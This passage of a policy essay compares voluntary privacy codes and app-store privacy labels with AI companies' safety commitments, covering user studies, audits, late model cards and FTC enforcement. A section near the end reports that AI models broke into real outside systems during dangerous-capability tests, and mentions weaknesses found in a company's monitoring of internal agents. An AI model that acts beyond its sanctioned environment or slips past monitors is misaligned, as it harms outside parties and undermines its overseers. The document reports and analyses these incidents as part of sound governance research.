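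AI companies can also revise their own commitments, which the adopters of a shared code can't do. A developer that disliked the app code could stop following it, but couldn't rewrite it and still claim to follow the same code. An AI company can change its framework one day and comply with the new version the next. Outsiders can argue about the pause commitment Anthropic dropped only because the company publishes a list of its changes. Anyone judging whether a company kept its promise therefore needs to compare its conduct with the version in force when keeping the promise would have hurt its interests.

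## User tests and adoption counts for the privacy codes

A researcher can catch a false app notice only if people agree on what belongs under each of its headings. In May 2013, two months before the final vote on the app code, Balebako, Shay and Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether people agree. The three had also taken part in the negotiations over the code, and *Is Your Inseam a Biometric?* describes both the negotiations and the experiment.

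### What people made of the categories

The 791 participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and each received a dollar for about 15 minutes' work. Each read ten short descriptions of apps, many based on real ones, listing what data the app collected and who received it. A fitness app, for example, recorded steps, sleep, weight and body fat, and notified sports and health companies when the user met a goal.

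The participants then sorted each kind of data and each recipient into the code's categories, or chose "None of the Above" or "Not Sure", for a total of 52 classifications. Of the participants, 416 saw only the category names, while 375 also saw the drafters' short definitions. Four experts who had taken part in the NTIA talks took the same survey.

Balebako and colleagues measured how much participants agreed with each other. They could not mark answers right or wrong because the negotiators had made concessions on the terms without necessarily agreeing on what they meant. They classed 23 of the 52 items as having low common understanding, meaning that no more than 60% of participants chose the most popular category for the item.

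| Item | Experts' top answer (of four) | Users' top answer | Share of users, names only | Share of users, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS location | Location (4) | Location | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Inseam | Biometrics (2) | Biometrics | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| Hours slept | Health (4) | Biometrics | 44.2% | 39.7% |
| History of videos | Browser history (4) | Browser history | 70.0% | 51.5% |
| Car insurer | None (4) | Consumer data reseller | 26.0% | 35.7% |

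The definitions helped people classify some items but misled them on others. The drafters defined biometrics as "information about your body", which apparently led many people to count a trouser measurement as biometric. They also mentioned video in the definition of user files, which may have made people less likely to put browser history in that category.

The code would be hardest to enforce for sleep data. A developer who listed it under biometrics would have contradicted all four experts, but could reply that users most often classified it that way.

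The list had no category for some data, such as user names, phone IDs and Social Security numbers. Participants seldom chose "None of the Above", which suggests that they thought the list covered everything. They might well have taken a notice with no entries as a promise that the app collected nothing.

People would probably understand the terms less well in practice than they did in the experiment. Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more comfortable with technology than most Americans, and the descriptions gave them more information than a real app would. But sorting data into categories is closer to a developer's task than a user's, and none of the participants saw a notice. The researchers also used the draft of April 29, 2013, which had seven kinds of data. The final code has eight, because the drafters separated browser history from phone and text logs. The researchers didn't test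 other wordings, so we can't tell which terms would have worked better.

### Why the working group ran no test

The negotiators' usability subgroup met several times but never ran a test. Its members couldn't agree on what a good result would be. If people read a notice and decided not to download the app, some of the developers' representatives would have called the notice a failure, and some privacy advocates a success.

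The group had no budget for user tests, and it was unclear whether the people who paid for them would get more control. Some participants didn't want to test wording they had struggled so hard to agree on. Others argued that usability had never been a goal. Money was probably the smallest of these obstacles, since the Carnegie Mellon experiment cost less than a thousand dollars, not counting the graduate students' time.

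The researchers released their results on July 17, about a week before the final meeting. This was too late to change the text much, and they later wrote that they should have started sooner. But they thought their study had encouraged the plans for further tests.

According to TrustArc's *What’s Next for the NTIA Mobile App Transparency Code?*, the certification company TRUSTe (TrustArc's former name) was organizing tests that August with the developers' group ACT and companies including Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. TRUSTe hoped to share results within months and expected the participants to finalize the code later that year. NTIA still lists the July 25, 2013 version of the code and no later meeting.

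### Who adopted the app code

Intuit, which makes accounting software, was the code's most visible adopter. In February 2013, five months before the vote, it announced that it planned to adopt the code, and NTIA called this a major milestone. By September 2014, six organizations had taken practical steps on the notices.

| Organization | What it did |
|---|---|
| Intuit | Put a notice in its QuickBooks Online mobile apps and gave the software for it away |
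| Lookout | Released free software for a notice in early 2014 |
| AVG | Put a notice in three of its apps |
| Application Developers Alliance | Helped Intuit offer its software to developers |
| TRUSTe | Hosted Intuit's notice during tests and planned one of its own |
| ACT | Tested a notice with a few developers |

Intuit said that the Alliance worked with 30,000 app developers. That is how many could have heard about the software, not how many used it. The law firm Day Pitney noted that Lookout, a mobile security company, had released its own software a week before Intuit announced its plans in March 2014. AVG had 182 million users across all its products (AVG, 2014), but to see the notice they had to open the app's menu, go to "About" and tap "Privacy Policy".

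Lookout and AVG sold security, and Intuit handled its customers' finances, so all three had more to gain than most companies from looking careful. The prediction about thin adoption was that companies like these would sign and the companies that caused the worry would not. The list fits that prediction, but it is too short and haphazard to be strong evidence.

There appears to be no count of how many apps across the app stores ever carried the notice. The best contemporary evidence is a September news report, *Data Privacy ‘Nutrition Labels’ for Web Users Slow to Catch On*, in which Lemos (2014) wrote that the efforts had "not spurred adoption" and that Intuit's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, showed hardly any activity. Intuit had released the software only two months earlier, and developers can copy code from GitHub without leaving a visible trace. Still, widespread use would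 probably have left more signs.

The poor uptake may have had other causes besides the lack of a legal threat. The participants had frozen the text for testing, so a cautious developer had reason to wait for the final version. Balebako and colleagues feared that developers would also reject the notice because it was confusing.

### Face recognition and drones

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed commercial face recognition twice. Its first report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, came out in July 2015, eleven months before the participants finished their best practices, so it can serve only as a baseline. GAO found that companies' privacy policies varied in whether and how they addressed face recognition. It also found that nobody fully knew how widely businesses used the technology, so an adoption rate would have been hard to calculate even with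 a list of companies that had adopted the best practices.

By 2020, when GAO published *Facial Recognition Technology*, companies could choose among at least eight voluntary frameworks, including NTIA's and others from the biometrics industry's association and the US Chamber of Commerce. GAO compared their principles and noted that none was mandatory, but its comparison did not include how many companies followed each one. The industry had also grown a great deal, with 99 participants submitting software to the government's accuracy tests in 2019, up from 16 in 2013. Many of the companies that the best practices were meant for had therefore probably taken no part in NTIA's talks.

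GAO read the privacy policies of 30 businesses that used face recognition and found that 29 included information specific to California's privacy law, which had taken effect that January. GAO picked the businesses to cover a range of industries, so they weren't a random sample. Some industry representatives also told GAO that state laws such as the one in Illinois had kept companies from testing or offering biometric technology there, which meant giving up business in those states.

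NTIA listed 21 supporters of the drone privacy practices, but supporting the practices did not mean adopting them. A count of adopters would have to cover drone operators, many of them small businesses.

### The labels that app stores required

Early on, the lawyers who drafted the app code considered involving the app stores. The September 2012 draft, *Mobile Application Transparency Code of Conduct*, would have had stores offer developers an optional field for a privacy notice and give users a way to report apps that had no notice.

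Since December 2020, Apple has required any developer who submits a new app or an update to its store to fill in a privacy label, a short standard summary of what data the app collects and why. Google began showing its own labels in April 2022 and required them from that July.

Apple's privacy labels took much longer to spread than Dark Reading's *With iOS's Privacy Nutrition Label, Apple Upstages Regulators* (2020) suggested when it credited Apple with forcing 1.85 million apps to reveal their practices with one software update. A developer who never updated an old app never had to add a label. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) tracked about 1.6 million apps and found that the share with a label rose from 42.1% in July 2021 to 70.1% in October 2022, mostly because new apps came in with one. *The Overview of Privacy Labels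 and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) puts the share in Google's store at 50.2%.

Apple's store offers a rare comparison between compulsory and voluntary adoption of the same notice, because developers could also label an old app without updating it. *Understanding iOS Privacy Nutrition Labels*, as cited by Balash and colleagues, found that only 2.7% of older apps gained a label voluntarily between April and November 2021. Uptake was this low even though the form was free and the store prominent. However, many of the older apps were probably abandoned, so active developers might have volunteered more often.

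### Whether the labels are true

Apple doesn't verify what developers put on the labels. For *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data each app sent out with its label. They found that 3,423 of the labels (67%) were wrong or incomplete, and nearly all of these left out some data or purpose. But they picked apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels already disagreed with their privacy policies, so the rate for the whole store is probably lower. In *Communications of the ACM*, Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon, cites a study of the German store in which at least 16% of apps sent data to third parties without disclosing it on the label.

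Many developers seem to have made honest mistakes. Xiao and colleagues checked the advice that 18 suppliers of app components gave developers about filling in the label, and found that 14 gave advice that was wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps but didn't tell developers to declare this. The NTIA drafters had excused developers who didn't know about such collection. Apple holds developers responsible for it, even though this doesn't give them the information they need.

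Other developers may have just wanted to finish the form. Of those who had to add a label to release an update, 50% declared that they collected no data, compared with 41% of those who added one voluntarily. Balash and colleagues suspect that many of these declarations are false, though they didn't test the apps. They also cite research finding that people download an app less when its label discloses sensitive data, so an honest developer can lose customers to a dishonest one.

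*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps and found at least one mismatch in over 90% of them. Khatun and Bello used a language model to read the policies and compared 14 kinds of data, once for collection and once for sharing. With 28 comparisons per app, a model that misread one in twenty at random would produce at least one false mismatch in about three out of four apps (1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76). Their finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagree is more informative. However, the developer writes both the label and the policy, so comparing them doesn't show whether either describes the app's behavior accurately.

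### Whether people understand them

The labels also have the same problem found in 2013. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that they misunderstood the labels. Most didn't know the labels existed, more than a year after Apple introduced them.

Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, first asked 46 people about all 116 terms on Apple's and Google's labels. For 40 of the 47 Google terms they had to define, at least two thirds of participants gave a correct or partly correct definition. The same was true of only 21 of the 41 Apple terms. The researchers then gave 383 people a multiple-choice survey on 27 of the terms that had caused trouble. Only 40.9% knew what Apple means by "Data Used to Track You" (data used for targeted advertising or sold to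 data brokers), and just 4.7% understood "Sensitive Info". Because the survey covered only difficult terms, these percentages don't measure how well people understand the labels as a whole.

Unlike Balebako and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues could mark answers as correct, because Apple and Google publish definitions. Either company can also change a confusing term without reopening a negotiation. Google uses separate terms for race, sexual orientation, and political or religious beliefs where Apple uses "Sensitive Info", and users in the first study understood all of these separate terms well. So an app store can define what a notice means and get most developers to post one, but neither Apple nor Google has made the notices reliably true.

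### Who could do this for AI?

Apple can act as a gatekeeper because iPhone developers need its store far more than it needs any one of them. Apple loses almost nothing by rejecting one app out of 1.6 million. Few businesses have such power over a frontier AI company.

Low adoption is also a smaller problem in frontier AI than it was for apps, since most of the leading companies have already published a safety framework. A gatekeeper would add little by asking for a copy. It would be more useful if it checked whether the company's tests and safeguards matched the framework. Apple has failed to do a similar check on apps' privacy labels.

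Government agencies could write such checks into their contracts. A company that lied to get paid could then face a fraud case and a much stronger penalty than a developer usually risks with a false label. The US government has already set conditions on the AI it buys, though not about catastrophic risk. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. But a company that dislikes the terms can give up government work and keep its other customers, whereas a developer rejected by Apple loses access to most iPhone users.

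Cloud providers can cut off the computing power a model runs on, which makes them look more like Apple. However, the largest of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build their own models and have invested in AI companies that rent their machines. If they turned away a frontier lab, they would lose a huge customer and perhaps part of their investment. They also can't cut off a lab that runs its own data centers.

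Insurers have the best reason to check a company's assurances, because they pay if those assurances turn out to be wrong. They can charge a careless lab more without banning anything. But they can also protect themselves by excluding AI accidents from their policies, and a company that isn't required to buy insurance can go without it. For both insurers and cloud providers, the evidence to look for is a case where one of them turned a lab away, or charged it more, because of what its checks found.

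## Audits: what AI companies did after promising

AI companies don't reach their customers through a gatekeeper like an app store, so academics and nonprofits have done most of the checking of AI safety promises. Few of them have inside access to the companies, so they mostly grade what the companies publish. They have found that the larger signatories did much of what they promised, but it is harder to find cases in which a company made a sacrifice because it had promised to.

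### The White House commitments, scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each promise its own public documents showed it had kept. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside tests, and stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024.

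The questions follow the wording of the commitments closely. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point for this promise, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or real authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

On average, the companies earned 53.3% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 4 points (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

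| Commitment | Questions | Average, all companies | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4 |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 2 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) | 3 | 35% | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
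| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% | 2 |

Anthropic, for example, scored 24 points. It earned all seven points for public reporting through the documents it published with its Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. It lost a point on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Anthropic had described access controls, but not a rule limiting access to staff who needed the weights. It got no points for educating workers because its courses teach people to use Claude and aren't aimed at workers or students in general.

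Anthropic got four of its 24 points automatically, because it made no models that produce audio or images and Wang and colleagues gave it full credit for marking such content. Without those questions, its score would fall only slightly, to 20 of 26 points (77%). The same correction lowers weaker companies' scores more, and Cohere would fall from 43% to 35%. About half of the companies got these automatic points, which is partly why marking AI content looks like the best-kept promise. It would still rank first without them, since the eight companies that do make audio or images averaged about 84%.

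Securing model weights was the worst-kept promise. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for it in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference is entirely due to the software company Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed table but is one of eleven companies with none in the summary. Either way, most signatories published nothing to show that they protect their weights as promised.

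Many of the 30 points have little to do with catastrophic risk. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that without promising to. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for publishing safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for all the listed risks, and only those two showed that they gave the government information they didn't give the public.

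### Did signing make the difference?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other signatories. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the forum's six members are the July signatories minus Inflection. Forum membership also directly earned a company two of the 30 points, because the forum is a place to share information about risks.

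The early signatories had only two more months to comply than the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the gap mostly reflects which companies the White House approached first, and is little evidence of what signing changed. Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had refused to sign, so they had no comparison group. They also searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing.

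A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apple reported that it had red-teamed its models by hand and automatically, but got no points for red-teaming because it hadn't said enough about the risks it covered or how it organized the work. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately. It may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details could help thieves.

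The promises also covered fewer models than the scoring did. Under the July text, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A signatory that never built such a model had promised very little. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model whether or not it was that powerful, which is a sensible way to compare companies but not a strict test of whether they kept their promises.

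Errors can also favor the companies. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%). Two people awarding points at random at the average rate would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. Customers have little chance of judging whether a company has kept a promise if two researchers with the same documents often disagree about it.

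### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit on one point, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks that March, including a draft from xAI. So at most twelve of the twenty signatories met the deadline, or eleven if the draft is excluded. At most ten of the original sixteen signatories met it.

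Some of the missing companies had little time, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments were still adding names to the list on February 7, three days before the summit opened. But lack of time no longer explains their absence. METR still lists the same twelve companies, with xAI's framework now final. Apparently, every signatory that has published a framework had produced at least a draft within weeks of the deadline.

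The deadline probably did some good. In August 2024, METR compared the frameworks of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later it had nine more to compare. Some of those companies might have written one anyway as customers and regulators took more interest, but it is less likely that so many would have finished in the same few weeks without a deadline. This is fairly good evidence that a public promise with a date made companies act, though publishing a document takes a large company very little effort.

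Putting a safety framework into practice takes more work than publishing one, and outsiders know less about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. For Anthropic, at least, this description is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### Late and missing reports

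The best-known lapses involve the reports that companies publish with new models, usually called model cards or system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. The card included little information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google added more at the end of April.

Google had called the March release experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. Google may well have run every test on time, but the public could use the model from the first day, and calling it experimental did not make it less capable of causing harm. The promise to publish a report is weaker than it seemed if a company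 can delay the report by calling a release experimental.

xAI was later. When it published its draft framework in February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months, but took six. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The results came out on August 20, the same day as the finished framework. For six weeks, then, outsiders had only an adviser's word that the tests existed.

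OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This is a reasonable way to save effort on minor releases, since the White House commitments required reports only on significant new models, but it lets the company decide which of its models are significant.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, which the group argued called for protections against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that it had complied because those protections were meant for models that could also work on their own over long periods. Nobody outside the company has the job of ruling on what its framework means, so the dispute over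 the voluntary promise went no further.

Other gaps don't break any promise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though state laws now impose some duties of this kind. Meta has promised to publish a description of how it wants its models to behave. It had not done so for its Muse Spark model by June 2026, but it had given no date.

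All of these companies, except perhaps xAI, defended themselves by interpreting their promises. None said that it had changed its mind about publishing safety reports, and the delays were short, from three weeks to a few months. Still, publishing a model card is among the easiest things an AI company has promised to do, and companies that did it late during a busy period may not hold back a finished model to keep a harder promise.

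### Grades for frameworks and practice

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each heading. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

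| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
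| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

We can infer little from a signature alone. Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba didn't, but their scores are nearly identical. Mistral signed and scored below both companies that hadn't. Among Chinese companies, signing has made no visible difference: the three signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) haven't published frameworks, and neither have Alibaba and DeepSeek. A similar comparison is hard to make in the US because nearly every frontier company there signed.

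The experts were harshest on "existential safety", meaning a company's preparations for AI that people might be unable to control, and gave no company more than a D+ in it. The experts also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the graders share its worries. This is a good reason not to treat the grades as neutral, since a panel of AI executives would surely have given higher ones. It is less of a reason to doubt the ranking, unless the graders also favor particular companies. They gave their best marks to a company they criticized sharply for its military work, which is some evidence against such favoritism.

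Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that anyone can examine the model. That is a fair objection to some of the index's headings, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta published its framework while it was releasing open models.

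From one edition to the next, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F. These drops may partly reflect changes in the grading, since the institute had also added a grader and two headings, on safety incidents and military use. xAI also didn't answer the survey this time, which left the graders with less to give it credit for.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, used a more mechanical method, checking each one against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a lot just by adopting practices that rivals already say they follow, which makes it harder to argue that the missing practices are impractical.

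Two of these assessments overlap, so their agreement that the frameworks are weak doesn't amount to two independent findings. The Future of Life Institute took its headings for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from the nonprofit SaferAI, and the 65 criteria fall under the same four headings. All of the assessments, including the White House study, also depend on what companies disclose, so a company that describes its work clearly will score better than one that does the same work without disclosing it.

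### When companies held back

Evidence that a framework constrained a company has to come from particular decisions. One of the best cases is from May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its third level of protections. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hadn't established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people without it.

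The protections included classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests and answers about such weapons, and tighter security for the weights. When Anthropic's researchers tested a similar set of classifiers earlier that year, running the model took 23.7% more computing. Classifiers also block some harmless questions, which annoys paying customers such as biologists.

Anthropic had some reason to add these protections even without its promise, since a massacre planned with Claude could ruin the company. But on the same day it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them. The two models faced the same competitors and the same public, but differed in how close they came to the threshold. This suggests that the threshold decided which model got the protections, and that Anthropic wasn't just adding them to everything to look careful.

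The case is weaker because Anthropic had relaxed one of the security requirements eight days earlier, and there is no public sign that the protections delayed the launch. So the framework probably made Anthropic spend money and accept some inconvenience sooner than it otherwise would have, but it did not make the company give up a product.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology under its own framework and switched on the matching safeguards. Like Anthropic, it said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence. It is encouraging that two rivals tightened their safeguards within weeks of each other instead of each waiting for the other to go first. But we would expect this both if their thresholds were working and if the companies had simply become worried about the same danger at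 the same time.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by keeping its Mythos model from general release. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost under $50. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

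Anthropic held back Mythos, which may have been the best model in the world, and gave up sales of it while rivals were close behind. But it is hard to credit Anthropic's framework for this, because none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks and Anthropic had not promised to hold the model back. It also had other reasons, including that its own customers run the software Mythos could break into. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself at considerable cost, but it does little to show that written commitments cause such restraint.

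On June 12, within days of Fable 5's release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. DW reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

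That June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners while officials assessed its capabilities. OpenAI agreed and released the model to the public on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Although this was formally a request, OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused, because the government had just taken its main competitor's best models off the market. This is how voluntary restraint should work under the theory of legislative threats. The threat came from an existing export-control power, and neither company's framework had much to do with it.

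OpenAI's partial halt to its work on Astra in August is the closest any company has come to the pause that frameworks were originally meant to produce. A company without a rule for Critical models might have kept training while its managers debated whether the problem was serious. But after the Hugging Face break-in and Washington's intervention in June, any careful company might have slowed down for a few weeks even without such a rule. The framework probably had more effect on which work OpenAI stopped than on whether it stopped. That still helps, because a company with a written rule loses less time in a crisis arguing about where to begin.

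Companies have since discussed pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers all depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms they can all verify. None of the companies has specified what would trigger a pause or who would end it. As in the example of the two labs, each is willing to pause if the others do, and so far none has had to give anything up.

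Companies' choices about what to publicize probably distort this whole record. They usually announce when they switch on new safeguards, because it looks responsible, but they have no reason to draw attention to how close a model came to a threshold when they decide it falls just short. They may also have delayed products without outsiders hearing about it, since they don't like to tell investors that a product is late.

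### Accidents during tests

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The companies had promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, and these tests were part of keeping that promise. So a company could keep its promise and still cause the kind of harm the promise was meant to prevent.

Frameworks mostly set out what a company must do once testing shows that a model is dangerous. To learn what a model can do at its worst, testers often remove its usual safeguards and give it tools. The model may then be more dangerous than it will ever be in a customer's hands, but many of a framework's protections apply only when the company releases it. The frameworks also focus heavily on people who would misuse a model, but no outsider was trying to misuse anything in these tests.

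METR and the Future of Life Institute had both given warnings. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which finished collecting its evidence in early June, before the companies disclosed the incidents, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is used broadly inside the company, rather than afterward. Google DeepMind had by then extended its framework to cover internal use, and Meta had promised to assess the catastrophic risks of such use regularly.

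The incidents show that a high grade for a framework is little evidence of safety against dangers its writers didn't think of. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic full marks for red-teaming, but none of their questions would have distinguished a well-contained test from a badly contained one. The incidents don't show that frameworks are useless, since a company can add rules for testing just as it added rules for release.

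### Watched by more people, but from further away

AI companies have adopted their commitments far more widely than companies adopted the privacy codes. Most leading American developers have published a framework, while only six organizations are known to have taken practical steps on the app notices.

Far more people are checking AI companies' promises than checked the privacy codes. After a year, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven White House signatories to report their progress, and six answered. Researchers have since scored the same promises question by question, and nonprofits regularly compare companies' safety frameworks and grade their conduct. METR, an outside group, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. By contrast, the app code's drafters couldn't agree on how to test whether people understood the privacy notice.

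When Xiao and colleagues audited privacy labels, they could compare an app's label with the data the app actually sent out, without needing the developer's permission. Most of the AI gradings have no second source to check companies' claims against. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify those claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

If researchers had graded app developers the same way, by reading their labels, many developers with false labels would have passed. There is no particular reason to think AI companies' reports are as unreliable as those labels, since specialists write them and rivals read them closely. But nobody can measure how reliable the reports are until outsiders can test the most important claims. METR and the government institutes currently come closest to doing this, but they need a company's cooperation to get internal access.

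## Enforcement records: what happened when promises were broken

Outside auditors mostly have to rely on what AI companies tell them, but an investigator with a subpoena can demand the records. The 2012 privacy plan relied on the FTC to investigate in this way and to bring deception cases against companies that broke the codes. There is no known case over any of the three codes. Some companies paid large sums over face recognition, but for breaking other promises or other laws.

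### What the FTC has to prove

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress and still uses it. The test has three parts:

1. The company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
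3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims about health or safety.

Suppose the maker of the flashlight app that copies address books announces that it follows the app code but leaves "Contacts" off the notice. A reasonable user would conclude that the app leaves the address book alone. The claim to follow the code is express, so the FTC can presume that it matters to users. The FTC would then have a deception case, unless one of the code's exemptions applies.

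The FTC has used this route to enforce another code. In August 2012, four weeks after the app talks opened, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The FTC charged, among other things, that Google had claimed to follow the online advertising networks' code while breaking the code's rule on disclosing data collection. But the FTC could seek a fine only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. A company's first deception usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, and the FTC can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

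The face recognition document only "encouraged" most practices, so the FTC would have had a much weaker case against a company that claimed to follow it but hadn't adopted them. The FTC would have had to argue that customers reasonably took the claim to mean the company had adopted those practices. That argument could succeed, because a seller is liable if its claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, but it is much harder to make than the argument about the flashlight app.

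A company that merely supports a code faces even less risk, because its support is an opinion, and the FTC generally doesn't act against honest opinions that consumers recognize as opinions. The company would be at risk only if its wording led customers to think it followed the code.

### The missing cases

In 2020, GAO described the FTC's powers and enforcement over face recognition and mentioned no case about NTIA's recommendations. This is only limited evidence that no such case exists, because GAO wasn't looking for one and didn't cover apps or drones. Only a full search of the FTC's complaints and orders since 2013 could rule one out, and even that would miss investigations the agency closed without announcing them.

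The likeliest reason for the absence is that few companies had adopted the codes, so there were few promises to break.

The FTC also needed the codes less than the 2012 plan implied. In December 2013, less than five months after the vote on the app code, it settled with the maker of Brightest Flashlight, an app that tens of millions of people had downloaded. The app had sent users' locations to advertising networks without disclosing this in its privacy policy. The FTC could rely on that policy even though the developer had never adopted NTIA's code. Privacy policies weren't always voluntary, either. NTIA's code included a reminder that California law might require developers to post one.

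### The law that reached face recognition

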